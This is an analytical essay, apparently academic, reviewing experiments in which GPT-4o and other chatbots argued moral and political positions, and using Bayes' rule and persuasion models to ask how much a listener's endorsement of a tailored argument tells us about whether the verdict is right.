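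The researchers recruited 3,089 adults through a commercial survey marketplace in November 2024, with quotas for age, gender, race or ethnicity, and region. Participants completed the moral foundations questionnaire and gave their initial views. After 212 people left, the researchers randomly assigned the remaining 2,877 to a conversation with GPT-4o (1,430 people) or no conversation (1,447). Each conversation lasted about six exchanges.

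GPT-4o was instructed to act as an expert persuader whose goal was to increase support for transgender rights. The instructions were modeled on deep canvassing, in which trained volunteers hold long, non-judgmental conversations with voters about their experiences and values. The model was to draw out the participant's values, affirm them, connect them to the issue, and finish by suggesting an action she could take. It was to avoid arguing with her directly.

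The researchers give examples of how the model adapted its case. For a participant who valued care, the arguments were about depression and anxiety among transgender people. For one who valued loyalty, they were about families standing by a transgender child, and about transgender veterans. A participant who valued authority got arguments about guidelines from medical organizations, and one who valued purity got arguments about religious teaching on human dignity.

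Immediately afterwards, people who had talked with GPT-4o expressed more support than those who had not. Their warmth toward transgender people was 3.9 to 5.2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, depending on how the researchers analyzed the data. The researchers asked the same questions again a week later. The table gives their most heavily adjusted estimates, with 95% intervals. Warmth is in points, and the other measures are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

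| Outcome | Immediately | One week later | Worst case, immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (0–100) | 3.94 (2.41 to 5.53) | 1.71 (−0.74 to 4.70) | −2.01 |
| Policy attitudes | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.14 |
| Intention to act | 0.23 (0.15 to 0.31) | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.17) | 0.07 |
| Combined index | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.30) | 0.10 (−0.02 to 0.23) | −0.05 |

The worst case in the last column comes from uneven dropout. In the conversation group, 12.2% of people quit before answering the final questions, against 1.5% of those who had no conversation. If the conversation mainly drove away people who disliked its message, those who stayed would look more supportive even if the model had persuaded nobody. Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics they had measured, including initial warmth, and the effects remained. But they couldn't adjust for unmeasured traits,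 such as how much a person dislikes being told what to think.

They therefore also calculated Lee bounds, which show how far unequal dropout could have distorted a result. If people without a conversation had quit at the higher rate, about 11% of those who finished would have been missing. For the lower bound, the researchers assumed that these were the least supportive people in the comparison group and removed them. This makes the remaining group look as supportive as possible, and the conversation as ineffective as possible. On this assumption, only the effect on intentions stays above zero. The assumption is extreme, as the researchers say, because it is unlikely that everyone who quit came from the bottom of the scale. Some immediate effect on warmth is still the most likely explanation, but its size is less certain than the ordinary interval suggests.

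The strong result for intentions also calls for some caution. Participants reported how likely they were to sign a petition, share messages about transgender rights or discuss the issue with friends. GPT-4o's instructions were to end by suggesting action, and it is easy to say yes to a similar question on a survey a minute later.

By the following week, the estimates for warmth and intentions had fallen by more than half, and none of the adjusted effects remained statistically significant once the researchers corrected for having analyzed each outcome in several ways. Only 1,155 people answered the second survey, which made the estimates less precise. The estimate for policy attitudes was 0.09 both times, but the smaller sample widened its interval to include zero. A small change in policy attitudes may therefore have lasted while the warmer feelings faded. By comparison, Broockman and Kalla's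 2016 study of face-to-face deep canvassing found effects on attitudes toward transgender people that lasted at least three months.

### Which values the model appealed to

The instruction to match each participant's values only partly worked. Crabtree and colleagues had another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate how heavily GPT-4o relied on each foundation in every conversation. They repeated the ratings with an OpenAI model and got nearly identical results. GPT-4o relied most on fairness in about nine conversations in ten, whatever the participant valued most, and care usually came second.

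GPT-4o did adapt somewhat. The share of its moral appeals that concerned loyalty was about 6 percentage points higher for a participant with the highest possible loyalty score than for one with the lowest. The equivalent differences were about 8 points for authority, 7 for purity, 24 for care and 26 for fairness. So even though it had every participant's scores, GPT-4o adapted much less to the binding values (loyalty, authority and purity) than to the individualizing ones (care and fairness).

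The researchers suggest several possible reasons. OpenAI's safety training may favor the language of harm and fairness, or the order of the examples in the prompt may have influenced the model. Fairness may be a safe choice when a model is unsure. The topic may also suit arguments about fairness, since the task was to argue for equal rights. If so, a better prompt would help only up to a point. A speaker can tailor an argument only with reasons that bear on the verdict, and for some verdicts, one value provides much stronger reasons than another.

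To see whether matching mattered, the researchers compared the two foundations GPT-4o relied on most with the two the participant scored highest on. Both matched in 36% of conversations, one matched in 48%, and neither matched in 16%. Among people who finished the conversation, a full match was associated with about 4.8 more points of warmth than no match (interval roughly 1 to 9). This comparison adjusted for initial warmth, political ideology, engagement in the conversation and several other characteristics. A week later, the association had disappeared.

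The 4.8-point difference is as large as the effect of the whole conversation, but it doesn't show that matching caused most of that effect, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to a good or a bad match. GPT-4o relied on fairness and care with nearly everyone, so it could match a participant's top two values simply because she valued fairness and care most. A model without access to the questionnaire would have matched her equally well by making the same case to everybody. The comparison is therefore largely between people with different values.

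Those people may also have been easier to persuade about this topic. In the main experiment, participants with higher scores on purity, loyalty or authority changed their policy attitudes less. Crabtree and colleagues adjusted the matching analysis for participants' ideology and their care and fairness scores, but they list no adjustment for purity, loyalty or authority scores. Part of the apparent benefit of matching could therefore be due to people who hold those three values strongly being harder to persuade.

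Another difficulty is that a participant's openness to the argument may affect both how well the model matches her values and how much her views change. Suppose she writes early on that everyone deserves equal treatment. GPT-4o then talks about fairness, and she ends the conversation more supportive. A hostile participant who keeps changing the subject gives the model less chance to match his values. Adjusting for engagement deals with some of this, but a four-point rating can't capture everything that makes one person more receptive than another.

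The researchers also used a finer measure of matching, the sum across foundations of the weight GPT-4o gave each one multiplied by the participant's score on it. Ten more points on this 100-point measure went with about 2 more points of warmth. But as they describe it, someone who rates all five foundations highly would get a high matching score whatever the model talked about. The two measures give consistent results, but neither separates what the model did from what the participant was like.

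The experiment's overall result can't show whether matching arguments to listeners' values made a difference, because the comparison group had no conversation. The effect of 4 or 5 points includes everything that happened in the conversation, such as learning new facts, thinking about the subject for several minutes, and working out which answers the researchers hoped for. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that they can't credit the effect to matching without a group that heard generic arguments. They call their evidence for matching suggestive, and think that personalization may help more in a responsive conversation than in a single message.

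### Recommendations in the user's moral language

Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding in advance who gets a matched message. An article on beppegrillo.it, the blog of the Italian comedian and politician Beppe Grillo, describes such an experiment, published in *Scientific Reports*. A chatbot made the same recommendation to different users, sometimes with arguments close to their moral values and sometimes with arguments further from them. The researchers based the wording on moral foundations theory.

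According to the article, users were more likely to accept a recommendation that matched their values, and were willing to pay more for the recommended service. The effect was stronger among people with more definite political convictions. Users who read matching arguments also felt more understood by the chatbot, which made them more likely to accept the recommendation and willing to pay more.

The article doesn't give the sample size or the size of the effects, so it is weak evidence about how much matching adds. It describes a comparison between closer and more distant arguments, with no neutral version, so the result could come from the wrong moral language putting users off, as in *Green and good*. The users were also choosing a service, and that choice can be sensible even if nobody's moral judgment is correct.

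The role of feeling understood is the more interesting result for moral advice. A listener might agree because she found an argument from loyalty convincing, or because a chatbot that talked about loyalty seemed to be on her side. Either way, she would accept the matched recommendation more often. But feeling understood is at most evidence about the chatbot, and it doesn't show whether the recommendation is right.

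### When the conclusion is unwelcome

Moral reframing is meant to help persuade listeners who dislike a conclusion, so it matters how they respond when a chatbot argues for it. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had chatbots discuss American defense spending with 336 people. One chatbot argued for a decrease, one argued for an increase and one was neutral. Participants rated their preferred spending from 1 (substantially less) to 8 (substantially more) before and after a conversation of at least six exchanges. The researchers had recruited 514 people in 2024, but about a third had connection problems or did not finish.

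On average, ratings fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that urged a decrease, fell by 0.25 with the neutral chatbot, and rose by 0.18 with the one that urged an increase. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the one that urged an increase had a clear effect, but the extra fall with the one that urged a decrease could be due to chance (P = 0.41). The paper nonetheless reports that both chatbots shifted opinions relative to the neutral one.

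Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people move away from the position a chatbot argues for. They say that more than half of liberals resisted the chatbot that urged more spending and a third of conservatives resisted the one that urged less. These figures look different when compared with those for people who talked with the neutral chatbot.

| Participants and chatbot | Wanted more afterwards | Wanted less afterwards | No change |
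|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, chatbot urging more | 23 of 62 | 7 of 62 | 32 of 62 |
| Liberals, neutral chatbot | 9 of 68 | 9 of 68 | 50 of 68 |
| Conservatives, chatbot urging less | 12 of 35 | 8 of 35 | 15 of 35 |
| Conservatives, neutral chatbot | 9 of 35 | 6 of 35 | 20 of 35 |

The researchers count 32 liberals as backfire cases, but these liberals didn't change their rating. Some of them argued fiercely with the chatbot, and a few may have wanted to give a lower rating than the scale allowed. But only seven liberals (11%) lowered their rating, while 37% raised it. Among those who talked with the neutral chatbot, 13% lowered theirs. These results are no sign of a backfire, and they suggest that many liberals could be persuaded of a conclusion that their side tends to oppose.

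Among conservatives, 12 of 35 wanted more spending after the chatbot had argued for less, but so did 9 of 35 who had talked with the neutral chatbot. That difference could easily be chance. The paper is also inconsistent about the twelve, because it reports elsewhere that eight of them chose a lower rating. Conservatives were harder to move toward less spending than liberals were toward more, but the evidence that the chatbot pushed conservatives toward more spending is weak.

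The experiment also did not compare matched reasons with mismatched ones. The researchers told both persuasive chatbots to appeal to fiscal conservatism, either to cut waste and deficits or to protect essential spending. For a conservative, the chatbots differed in whether their conclusion suited her politics. One urged conservatives to cut the military budget because the government wastes money. This is a fairly good example of moral reframing, though not a pure one, because the chatbot also suggested spending the money on education and healthcare. It persuaded only 8 of 35 conservatives, two more than the neutral chatbot did. Wise and colleagues also inferred people's values from their political labels instead of measuring them.

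### How much matching adds

The figures from Crabtree and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much matching could contribute. If a full match counts as 1, a match on one value as 0.5 and no match as 0, the average match in their conversations was about 0.6. If the association of 4.8 points were entirely causal, this much matching would have added about 2.9 points compared with a model that always missed the participant's top two values. That would be most of the immediate effect on warmth.

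But a generic chatbot that argued from fairness and care would match many participants' values without knowing anything about them. If its average match were 0.5, giving it the questionnaire answers would have added about half a point of warmth. If its average match were 0.4, the answers would have added about one point, or a quarter of the conversation's effect. Nobody has measured the generic average, but GPT-4o changed its appeals so little in response to the binding values that a large difference seems unlikely. These figures are probably too high, since at least some of the association is likely to come from differences between the participants.

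An estimate of this size fits the other evidence on conversations. In the British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, information about the listener added less than half a point, and models told to use moral reframing were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade. The topics, scales and prompts differed, so the match is only rough. Still, GPT-4o would probably have achieved most of its effect in six exchanges by giving everyone a good argument based on fairness.

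A minority of listeners could benefit more than the average suggests. In 16% of the conversations, GPT-4o relied on neither of the participant's two main values, and a model that followed its instructions better might have persuaded some of those people. Their agreement would also be the hardest to interpret. If a listener who cares most about purity accepts a policy only after hearing a purity argument, she may have recognized a reason that the usual arguments left out, or she may have responded to familiar language attached to a weak reason.

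## How much an endorsement tells us about the verdict

Persuasion experiments measure how often a model wins agreement. To use that agreement as evidence for a verdict, a researcher also needs to know how often people would have agreed if the verdict had been wrong. Suppose a model persuades 90% of its listeners of a correct verdict. Their agreement is strong evidence for the verdict if the model would have persuaded only 10% of them of a wrong one, but it is no evidence if the model would still have persuaded 90%.

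### Bayes' rule for a verdict

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that the verdict is right after an endorsement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

An endorsement supports a verdict only to the extent that it is more likely when the verdict is right than when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the endorsement if the verdict is right by its probability if the verdict is wrong. A ratio of 1.5 turns even odds (a probability of 50%) into odds of 1.5 to 1 (60%), and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls news neutral if it leaves every possible starting opinion unchanged, and shows that this happens exactly when the news is equally likely under every hypothesis.

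"Right" here means right whether or not this listener endorses the verdict. Some philosophers think a person's considered endorsement helps make a verdict right for her, and on their view rightness is harder to separate from endorsement. The calculation also treats a verdict as either right or wrong, although real policies can be partly justified.

The phrase "if the verdict is wrong" also needs care, because many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise. If so, it may be impossible for a right verdict to have been wrong in the same circumstances. We can avoid this problem by reading the probabilities as frequencies. Imagine a large collection of disputed verdicts that all look equally plausible before anyone argues for them. The likelihood ratio is how often people endorse the right ones divided by how often they endorse the wrong ones. Nobody has a definitive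 list of which verdicts in such a collection are right, so the numbers below are invented. They show how the quantities depend on each other, but they are not estimates of how large the quantities are in practice.

### One framing and ten framings

Suppose a model has only one way of arguing for a verdict, and the listener agrees with probability 0.3 if the verdict is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio for an endorsement is 1.5, so an endorsement raises the probability that the verdict is right from 50% to 60%. The ratio for a refusal is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, so a refusal lowers that probability from 50% to 47%.

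Now suppose the model has ten framings and tries them in turn until the listener agrees. The researcher learns only whether the listener agreed in the end. If the framings succeed or fail independently, the probability that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰ (2.8%) for a right verdict and 0.8¹⁰ (10.7%) for a wrong one. The model therefore gets agreement 97.2% of the time for right verdicts and 89.3% of the time for wrong ones, a ratio of 1.09.

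| Framings available | Agreement if right | Agreement if wrong | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes, after an endorsement | 50% becomes, after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 1.50 | 60% | 47% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 48.8% | 1.35 | 57% | 40% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 67.2% | 1.24 | 55% | 34% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 89.3% | 1.09 | 52% | 21% |

With ten framings, endorsements are common and provide almost no evidence that the verdict is right. Refusals are now informative, because they are almost four times as likely when the verdict is wrong as when it is right, but they are rare.

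A researcher who could see each attempt would learn more. Agreement on the first attempt still has a ratio of 1.5, and each earlier refusal multiplies that by 0.875. By the fifth attempt the ratio is 0.88, so an endorsement after four refusals counts slightly against the verdict. On the tenth attempt it is 0.45. But a model that could predict the listener's responses well enough could choose a successful framing beforehand and present only that one. She would agree on the first attempt, and the researcher would have no refusals to count.

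Existing models are probably far from getting ten independent chances to persuade a listener by tailoring arguments to her. In the British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, information about the listener added less than half a point of persuasion, which is hard to reconcile with that many chances. A model that knows nothing about the listener in advance can still get many chances by making one argument after another in a long conversation, and the same arithmetic then applies to it.

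### When framings succeed or fail together

Independence is a strong assumption. A listener might reject one argument for presumed consent because she distrusts hospitals, and she would then probably reject the other nine too. In the extreme case, anyone who would accept one framing would accept them all, so ten framings produce no more agreement than one, and the ratio stays at 1.5.

When the dependence is less extreme, the result depends on what the verdict's merit affects. Suppose 60% of listeners are open to persuasion if the verdict is right and 40% if it is wrong, and each framing works on an open listener half the time. One framing still persuades 30% of listeners if the verdict is right and 20% if it is wrong. Ten framings persuade nearly all the open listeners, so agreement rises to about 60% and 40%. The ratio is still 3 to 2, so an endorsement is as informative as it was with one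 framing.

Suppose instead that 40% of listeners are open to persuasion whether the verdict is right or wrong, and that each framing works on an open listener three-quarters of the time if the verdict is right and half the time if it is wrong. One framing again persuades 30% of listeners if the verdict is right and 20% if it is wrong. Ten framings persuade about 40% either way, so an endorsement provides almost no evidence about the verdict. The extra attempts remove the difference because it was only in how easily open listeners agreed. In the earlier case, they left the difference in place because it was in who could be persuaded at all. A researcher who had tested only one framing could not tell these cases apart.

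### Many listeners and one persuader

The ratios for several listeners' endorsements can be multiplied only if, given whether the verdict is right, one person's agreement has no bearing on another's. Under that assumption, ten endorsements with a ratio of 1.09 each would give a combined ratio of about 2.3, and a few hundred would amount to near-certainty. The assumption fails when the same model argued with all the listeners and the researcher is unsure how skilled it is.

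Suppose the researcher thinks two possibilities are equally likely. Either the model is highly skilled and persuades 95% of listeners whether or not the verdict is right, or it has only the single framing, which persuades 30% of listeners when the verdict is right and 20% when it is wrong. One endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.09. If all ten listeners agree, the combined ratio is almost exactly 1, because that result is quite likely for the skilled persuader and extremely unlikely for the weak one. The researcher should conclude that the model is highly skilled and was just as likely to win the same agreement for a wrong verdict. Three endorsements out of ten would be better evidence for the verdict, with a ratio of about 1.3, because the skilled persuader would hardly ever persuade so few.

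Even a large experiment with a single model doesn't show whether the model's success at persuading people depends on the merit of its verdicts. More participants only make the estimate of how persuasive it is more precise.

Agreement usually seems to be stronger evidence for a verdict when it comes from very different people, but tailoring the argument to each listener weakens that evidence. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) gives examples in which a persuader can win over two dissimilar listeners with separate private messages, although no public message would persuade them both. If a liberal and a conservative accept presumed consent after hearing the same argument, that argument has withstood two sets of doubts, whereas separate arguments would each have withstood only one.

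### The sceptical argument

These calculations suggest a general argument against relying on tailored endorsements:

1. An endorsement is evidence for a verdict only if it is likelier when the verdict is right than when it is wrong.
2. Tailoring raises agreement with right and wrong verdicts alike.
3. So the endorsement of a tailored argument is weak evidence for the verdict.

Premise 1 follows from Bayes' rule. Premise 2 is ambiguous because "alike" can mean several things. If tailoring doubles agreement rates of 30% and 20% to 60% and 40%, their ratio remains 1.5 and an endorsement is as strong evidence as before. If tailoring instead adds 40 percentage points to each, the rates become 70% and 60% and the ratio falls to 1.17. The conclusion follows only if tailoring brings the ratio closer to 1.

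High rates of agreement push the ratio of agreement for right verdicts to agreement for wrong ones closer to 1, because no rate can exceed 100%. If a model wins agreement for 80% of wrong verdicts, the ratio can't be above 1.25. Experiments in which one system argues for opposite verdicts are relevant because at most one of the two can be right. The ratio falls much less when rates of agreement are low or tailoring has little effect. Adding half a percentage point to both 30% and 20%, for example, would lower the ratio only from 1.50 to 1.49. On present evidence, most of the reason for caution about endorsements also applies to generic arguments.

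A defender of tailored endorsements can also argue that tailoring helps right verdicts more than wrong ones, because right verdicts may have more good arguments available. If a model could find ten framings for a right verdict and only three for a wrong one, with the same success rates as before, it would win agreement 97.2% of the time for the right verdict and 48.8% for the wrong one. The ratio would be about 2, better than the 1.5 from a single generic framing. Such an imbalance is plausible for easy questions, since it would be hard to find ten respectable arguments for breaking a promise on a whim. It is much less obvious that the right side has more arguments on contested questions like presumed consent, where suffering, liberty and community each supply reasons for both sides.

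Tailoring may also remove misunderstandings that block sound arguments. Suppose a listener opposes presumed consent because she thinks nobody could opt out. A generic argument about waiting lists won't address her mistake, but a model that learns of it can correct it. If the policy is right, she may now see why. If it is wrong, the good objections remain, so agreement should rise less. But a model trying to persuade her has reason to correct only the mistakes that keep her from agreeing. Another listener may support the policy because she wrongly believes it would end the waiting list within a year, and the model could win her endorsement by leaving that belief alone. The objection is strongest for a model that corrects mistakes whichever side they favour.

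Finally, a listener who knows that the model chose its reasons to suit her can discount them. If she demands more from an argument before she agrees, she should accept wrong verdicts less often, and her endorsement should regain some of its value as evidence. Economists have worked out when such discounting succeeds in models where a persuader wants a particular decision regardless of the truth and a listener wants to decide correctly.

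### Listeners who know what the persuader wants

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a case with conditions that favor the listener. A prosecutor and a judge both start out believing there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if that probability reaches 50%, and the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

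Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always gives an incriminating result for a guilty defendant and gives the same result for an innocent defendant with probability 3/7. The likelihood ratio of that result is 7/3, which turns the judge's initial odds of 3 to 7 into even odds, just enough for a conviction. All the guilty defendants (30%) and 3/7 of the innocent ones (another 30%) get an incriminating result. So the judge convicts 60% of defendants, half of whom are innocent.

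The judge has made no error. Bayes' rule requires only that her later probabilities average out to her original 30%, and they do, since she ends up at 50% for 60% of defendants and at zero for the other 40%. The prosecutor has made convictions frequent but barely justified, while she acquits only when innocence is proven. The model with ten framings produced the same pattern of common, weak endorsements and rare, informative refusals. Knowing the prosecutor's motive protects the judge from being misled on average, but it doesn't make her convictions good evidence of guilt. Someone who saw only the list of convictions would not know that each one was borderline.

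This result depends on the prosecutor committing in advance to an investigation and to an honest report. Kamenica (2019) points out that persuaders in other models of communication have less power to commit. A chatbot normally makes no such commitment. But *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova, 2022) shows that a persuader who only chooses which verifiable information to reveal can sometimes do equally well without one. The conditions are that the listener has two options, that the persuader's preference between them doesn't depend on the truth, and that there are enough possible states of the world. A chatbot instructed to win a yes-or-no endorsement meets the first two.

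Scepticism is more effective in Milgrom's model of a salesman, who can withhold any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, she assumes it is very unfavourable, so his best strategy is to disclose everything. If she has time for only a few pieces of data, he shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes the rest are no better than the worst one she saw.

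Someone who hears a moral argument is more like the buyer with limited time. There is no complete list of considerations that bear on presumed consent, so she can't tell what the model left out. She can still assume that anything omitted would have helped the argument less than what was included, and might have badly weakened it.

In *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) apply similar reasoning to sellers who use personal data. A product has two features, and the seller can show the buyer only one. If he knows her tastes, he picks the one she will like more. Suppose each feature is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to her, and the one she sees is worth 0.8. An unwary buyer thinks he picked at random, so she expects the other to be worth 0.5 and values the product at 1.3. A wary buyer realizes that the other must be worth less than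 0.8, so she expects it to be worth 0.4 and values the product at 1.2.

The unwary buyer is too optimistic, while the wary one is right on average. For many common distributions of value, the wary buyer learns more from a feature picked to please her than from one picked at random, because she can infer that the other feature is no better. This supports the objection about discounting. If a listener knows that a capable model chose the best argument it could find for someone with her values, and that argument is weak, she has reason to think the whole case is weak.

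But to discount by the right amount, the listener has to know how much choice the persuader had. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a persuader who runs one public experiment, may then run others in private, and reveals only the results he likes. If the listener knows the maximum number of private experiments he can run, he can prove he is hiding nothing by making them all uninformative and showing her every result. If she is uncertain enough about that maximum, and he could gain by selectively disclosing private results after his ideal public experiment, he cannot persuade her as effectively as someone who could promise to run only the public experiment.

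A person who hears one good argument from a chatbot usually doesn't know whether the model had one framing available or ten. In the earlier example, her agreement is evidence with a ratio of 1.5 if the model had one framing and 1.09 if it had ten.

### Interpretations of facts that everyone accepts

In these models, the listener knows what each piece of evidence means, and the persuader controls only which evidence she gets. But much moral argument concerns facts that both sides accept. People may agree on how many donors a country has and how its register works, and still disagree about what follows. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) uses the term "informational persuasion" for both selectively disclosing private information and using stories or other models to frame public information.

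Schwartzstein and Sunderam model a persuader who uses stories. He can't change or hide the data, but he can propose a way of interpreting it. The listener compares the interpretations she has heard and adopts the one that makes the data most probable, given what she already believed.

In their main example, an investor considers an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. Every company actually had the same unknown chance of success, and the investor initially considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. On this true account, the record has a probability of 1.7%, and the next company has a 57% chance of succeeding. The persuader proposes that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies matter to the forecast. On this account, the record has a probability of 8.3%, and the next company has an 80% chance of succeeding.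 The false account fits the record five times as well as the true one, so the investor accepts it.

She goes wrong partly because she ignores that the persuader chose where to place the change after seeing the record. He could have placed it after any of the first four companies. If she gave those four versions equal weight, their average probability would be 3.8%, and the false account's advantage over the truth would shrink from a factor of 5 to 2.3, so she would still prefer it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam likewise report that their main results hold when listeners are more sceptical of biased persuaders.

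This casts doubt on the idea that there must be more good arguments for right verdicts than for wrong ones. The entrepreneur has one true history and many possible false ones, and the persuader can pick whichever fits. The analogy is loose, since a moral argument doesn't assign a probability to the facts in this way. But a model has a similar freedom if it is given a conclusion to defend and can then choose which of several principles to apply to the case.

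The better a story fits the data and the listener's existing beliefs, the less surprising the data look and the less they change her mind. No story could convince a basketball fan that one successful free throw reveals the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time. Competition between persuaders strengthens this effect, because each has to propose a story that fits better than his rival's, and such stories leave the listener's beliefs close to where they began. If all the evidence in a trial is open to interpretation, a juror who hears both sides makes the same decision as she would have made without the evidence. Her verdict then reflects her starting opinion and is not the outcome of a fair test between the arguments.

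Aina (2024), in *Tailored Stories*, considers a persuader who doesn't know what the listener has seen or will see. He offers several stories in advance, each suited to a different observation, and she adopts the one that best fits what she observed. The stories are tailored to possible observations and needn't depend on who the listener is.

Aina's example is a politician who spreads two stories before an election. In one, the count is accurate, so the reported result is correct 99% of the time. In the other, the count is rigged against him, and officials would report him as the winner only 1% of the time if he had really won and 50% of the time if he had lost. Suppose a voter starts 70% confident that he will be the rightful winner. If officials report that he won, the first story fits the report better and her confidence rises above 99%. If they report that he lost, the second story fits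 better and her confidence still rises, to 82%. A voter who starts at 30% adopts the stories the other way round and ends up below 1% in both cases.

If the first voter had only one story, good and bad news could not both raise her confidence. Because she has two, she will recognize the politician as the winner whatever officials report. She would do so whether or not he had won, so her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. An advocate of presumed consent could use the same method. He can point to the lives saved if donations rise after the law changes, or say that the law was always about what neighbours owe each other if they don't. A listener who accepts both arguments will find support for the policy in either outcome.

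How far the persuader can move a listener depends on where she starts. With two possible truths and two possible observations, he can lead a listener who starts at 50% to any belief, whatever she observes. The more confident she already is in either direction, the less he can move her. In another of Aina's examples, a financial adviser wants clients to bet on a rising market. With optimistic clients, he does as well as possible without knowing what past performance they have seen. Knowing this would help him with pessimistic clients, so personal information helps him only when his audience is hard to persuade.

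*Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion* (2026) shows that even a persuader who knew what every person thought and could address each one separately could not produce every combination of beliefs in an informed audience, because he can add to what people know but can't make them forget it. This limit gives less protection to people who have thought little about an issue. Their agreement also seems the most useful test of an argument, since they had not made up their minds before they heard it.

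## Whether the same system can win agreement for opposite verdicts

Nobody has a list of which contested verdicts are right, so researchers can't directly measure how much more often people endorse the right ones. An opposite-verdict comparison gets around part of this problem. Researchers have the same system write arguments for a verdict and for its opposite, with equal effort, and compare how often people endorse each. At most one of the two verdicts can be right, so a system that wins about as much agreement for both must be winning a good deal of it for a wrong one, even if nobody knows which one that is.

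The trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues took this form. When ChatGPT gave an argument with its advice, 70% of listeners agreed with advice to push the stranger and 73% agreed with advice not to. If one of these answers is right, listeners were at most 1.04 times as likely to agree with it as with the wrong one, so the likelihood ratio for this question is at most 1.04.

If nobody reacts against the advice by choosing the opposite, the same figures suggest that roughly 43% of people would have endorsed whichever verdict ChatGPT argued for. The others hold their view whatever it recommends: 27% think pushing is right, since they favored it despite advice against it, and 30% think it is wrong. So about three in five of those who endorsed pushing when ChatGPT argued for it would have endorsed not pushing if ChatGPT had argued for that instead.

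For a fair comparison, listeners must be randomly assigned to the side they hear, because people who start on different sides may differ in how easily they change their minds. The system also needs equally good instructions and equal time for both sides. Even then, the model's training text may have included better material for one side.

### Rules against consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) made two chatbots from GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules (deontology), and the other judged acts by their consequences for everyone's well-being (utilitarianism).

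The first experiment had three waves. People judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, and a week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, chosen at random. After each discussion they decided whether the act was appropriate. Two weeks later they judged the dilemmas alone again. The final sample was 124 people, who had 6,106 exchanges with the chatbots, or two to three per dilemma.

A person who refuses to harm one person to save several may be following a rule against harm, or she may not care much about the several. To separate these, Lyu and colleagues used a method that the psychologists Conway and Gawronski published in 2013, called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act has the better overall outcome, so rules and consequences conflict. In the other ten, a similar act has a poor outcome, so both count against it. If C is the share of the no-conflict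 dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm, and I is the share of the conflict dilemmas in which she rejects it, then

consequence score = C − I

rule score = I / (1 − consequence score)

The formulas assume that a person decides by consequences some of the time, and that the rule score is how often she rejects harm the rest of the time. Suppose she rejects harm in nine of the ten no-conflict dilemmas and six of the ten conflict ones. Her consequence score is 0.3 and her rule score is 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. If she later rejects harm in only three of the conflict dilemmas, her consequence score doubles to 0.6, while her rule score falls only to 0.75.

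The table gives the average scores in standard deviations, with zero as the average across all three waves.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Consequences | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequence-based | Rules | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequence-based | Consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

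Each chatbot moved people toward its own principles and had no significant effect on the other score. After the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule score and 0.98 on the consequence score. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the shift toward rules fades somewhat while the shift toward consequences stays stable, but the evidence for this is thin. The rule score fell by 0.23 and the consequence score by 0.16. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are too close to suggest that one kind of persuasion lasts longer.

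Random assignment shows that the chatbots led people to different judgments. But the experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how far each chatbot moved people from the answers they would have given on a second attempt alone. People also judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered what they decided during the discussions. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit such memories, and interpret the lasting difference as a sign that people had internalized the arguments.

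Dropout could also have affected the results, since 34 of the 160 people recruited missed at least one wave. If people who disliked their chatbot's reasoning were more likely to leave, the estimates are too high. The groups ended with 60 and 64 people, so dropout seems to have been similar for both chatbots.

The researchers did not vary whether the arguments fitted people's existing values. Each chatbot had its own principles and argued from them with everyone, although it could respond to what a person said. GPT-4o could therefore win people over to conflicting principles without choosing the principles to suit each person.

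### From dilemmas to policies

A second experiment with 274 Americans added a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, people who talked with the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on rules and 0.75 lower on consequences. Those who talked with the consequence-based chatbot scored 0.67 higher on consequences but did not differ significantly on rules.

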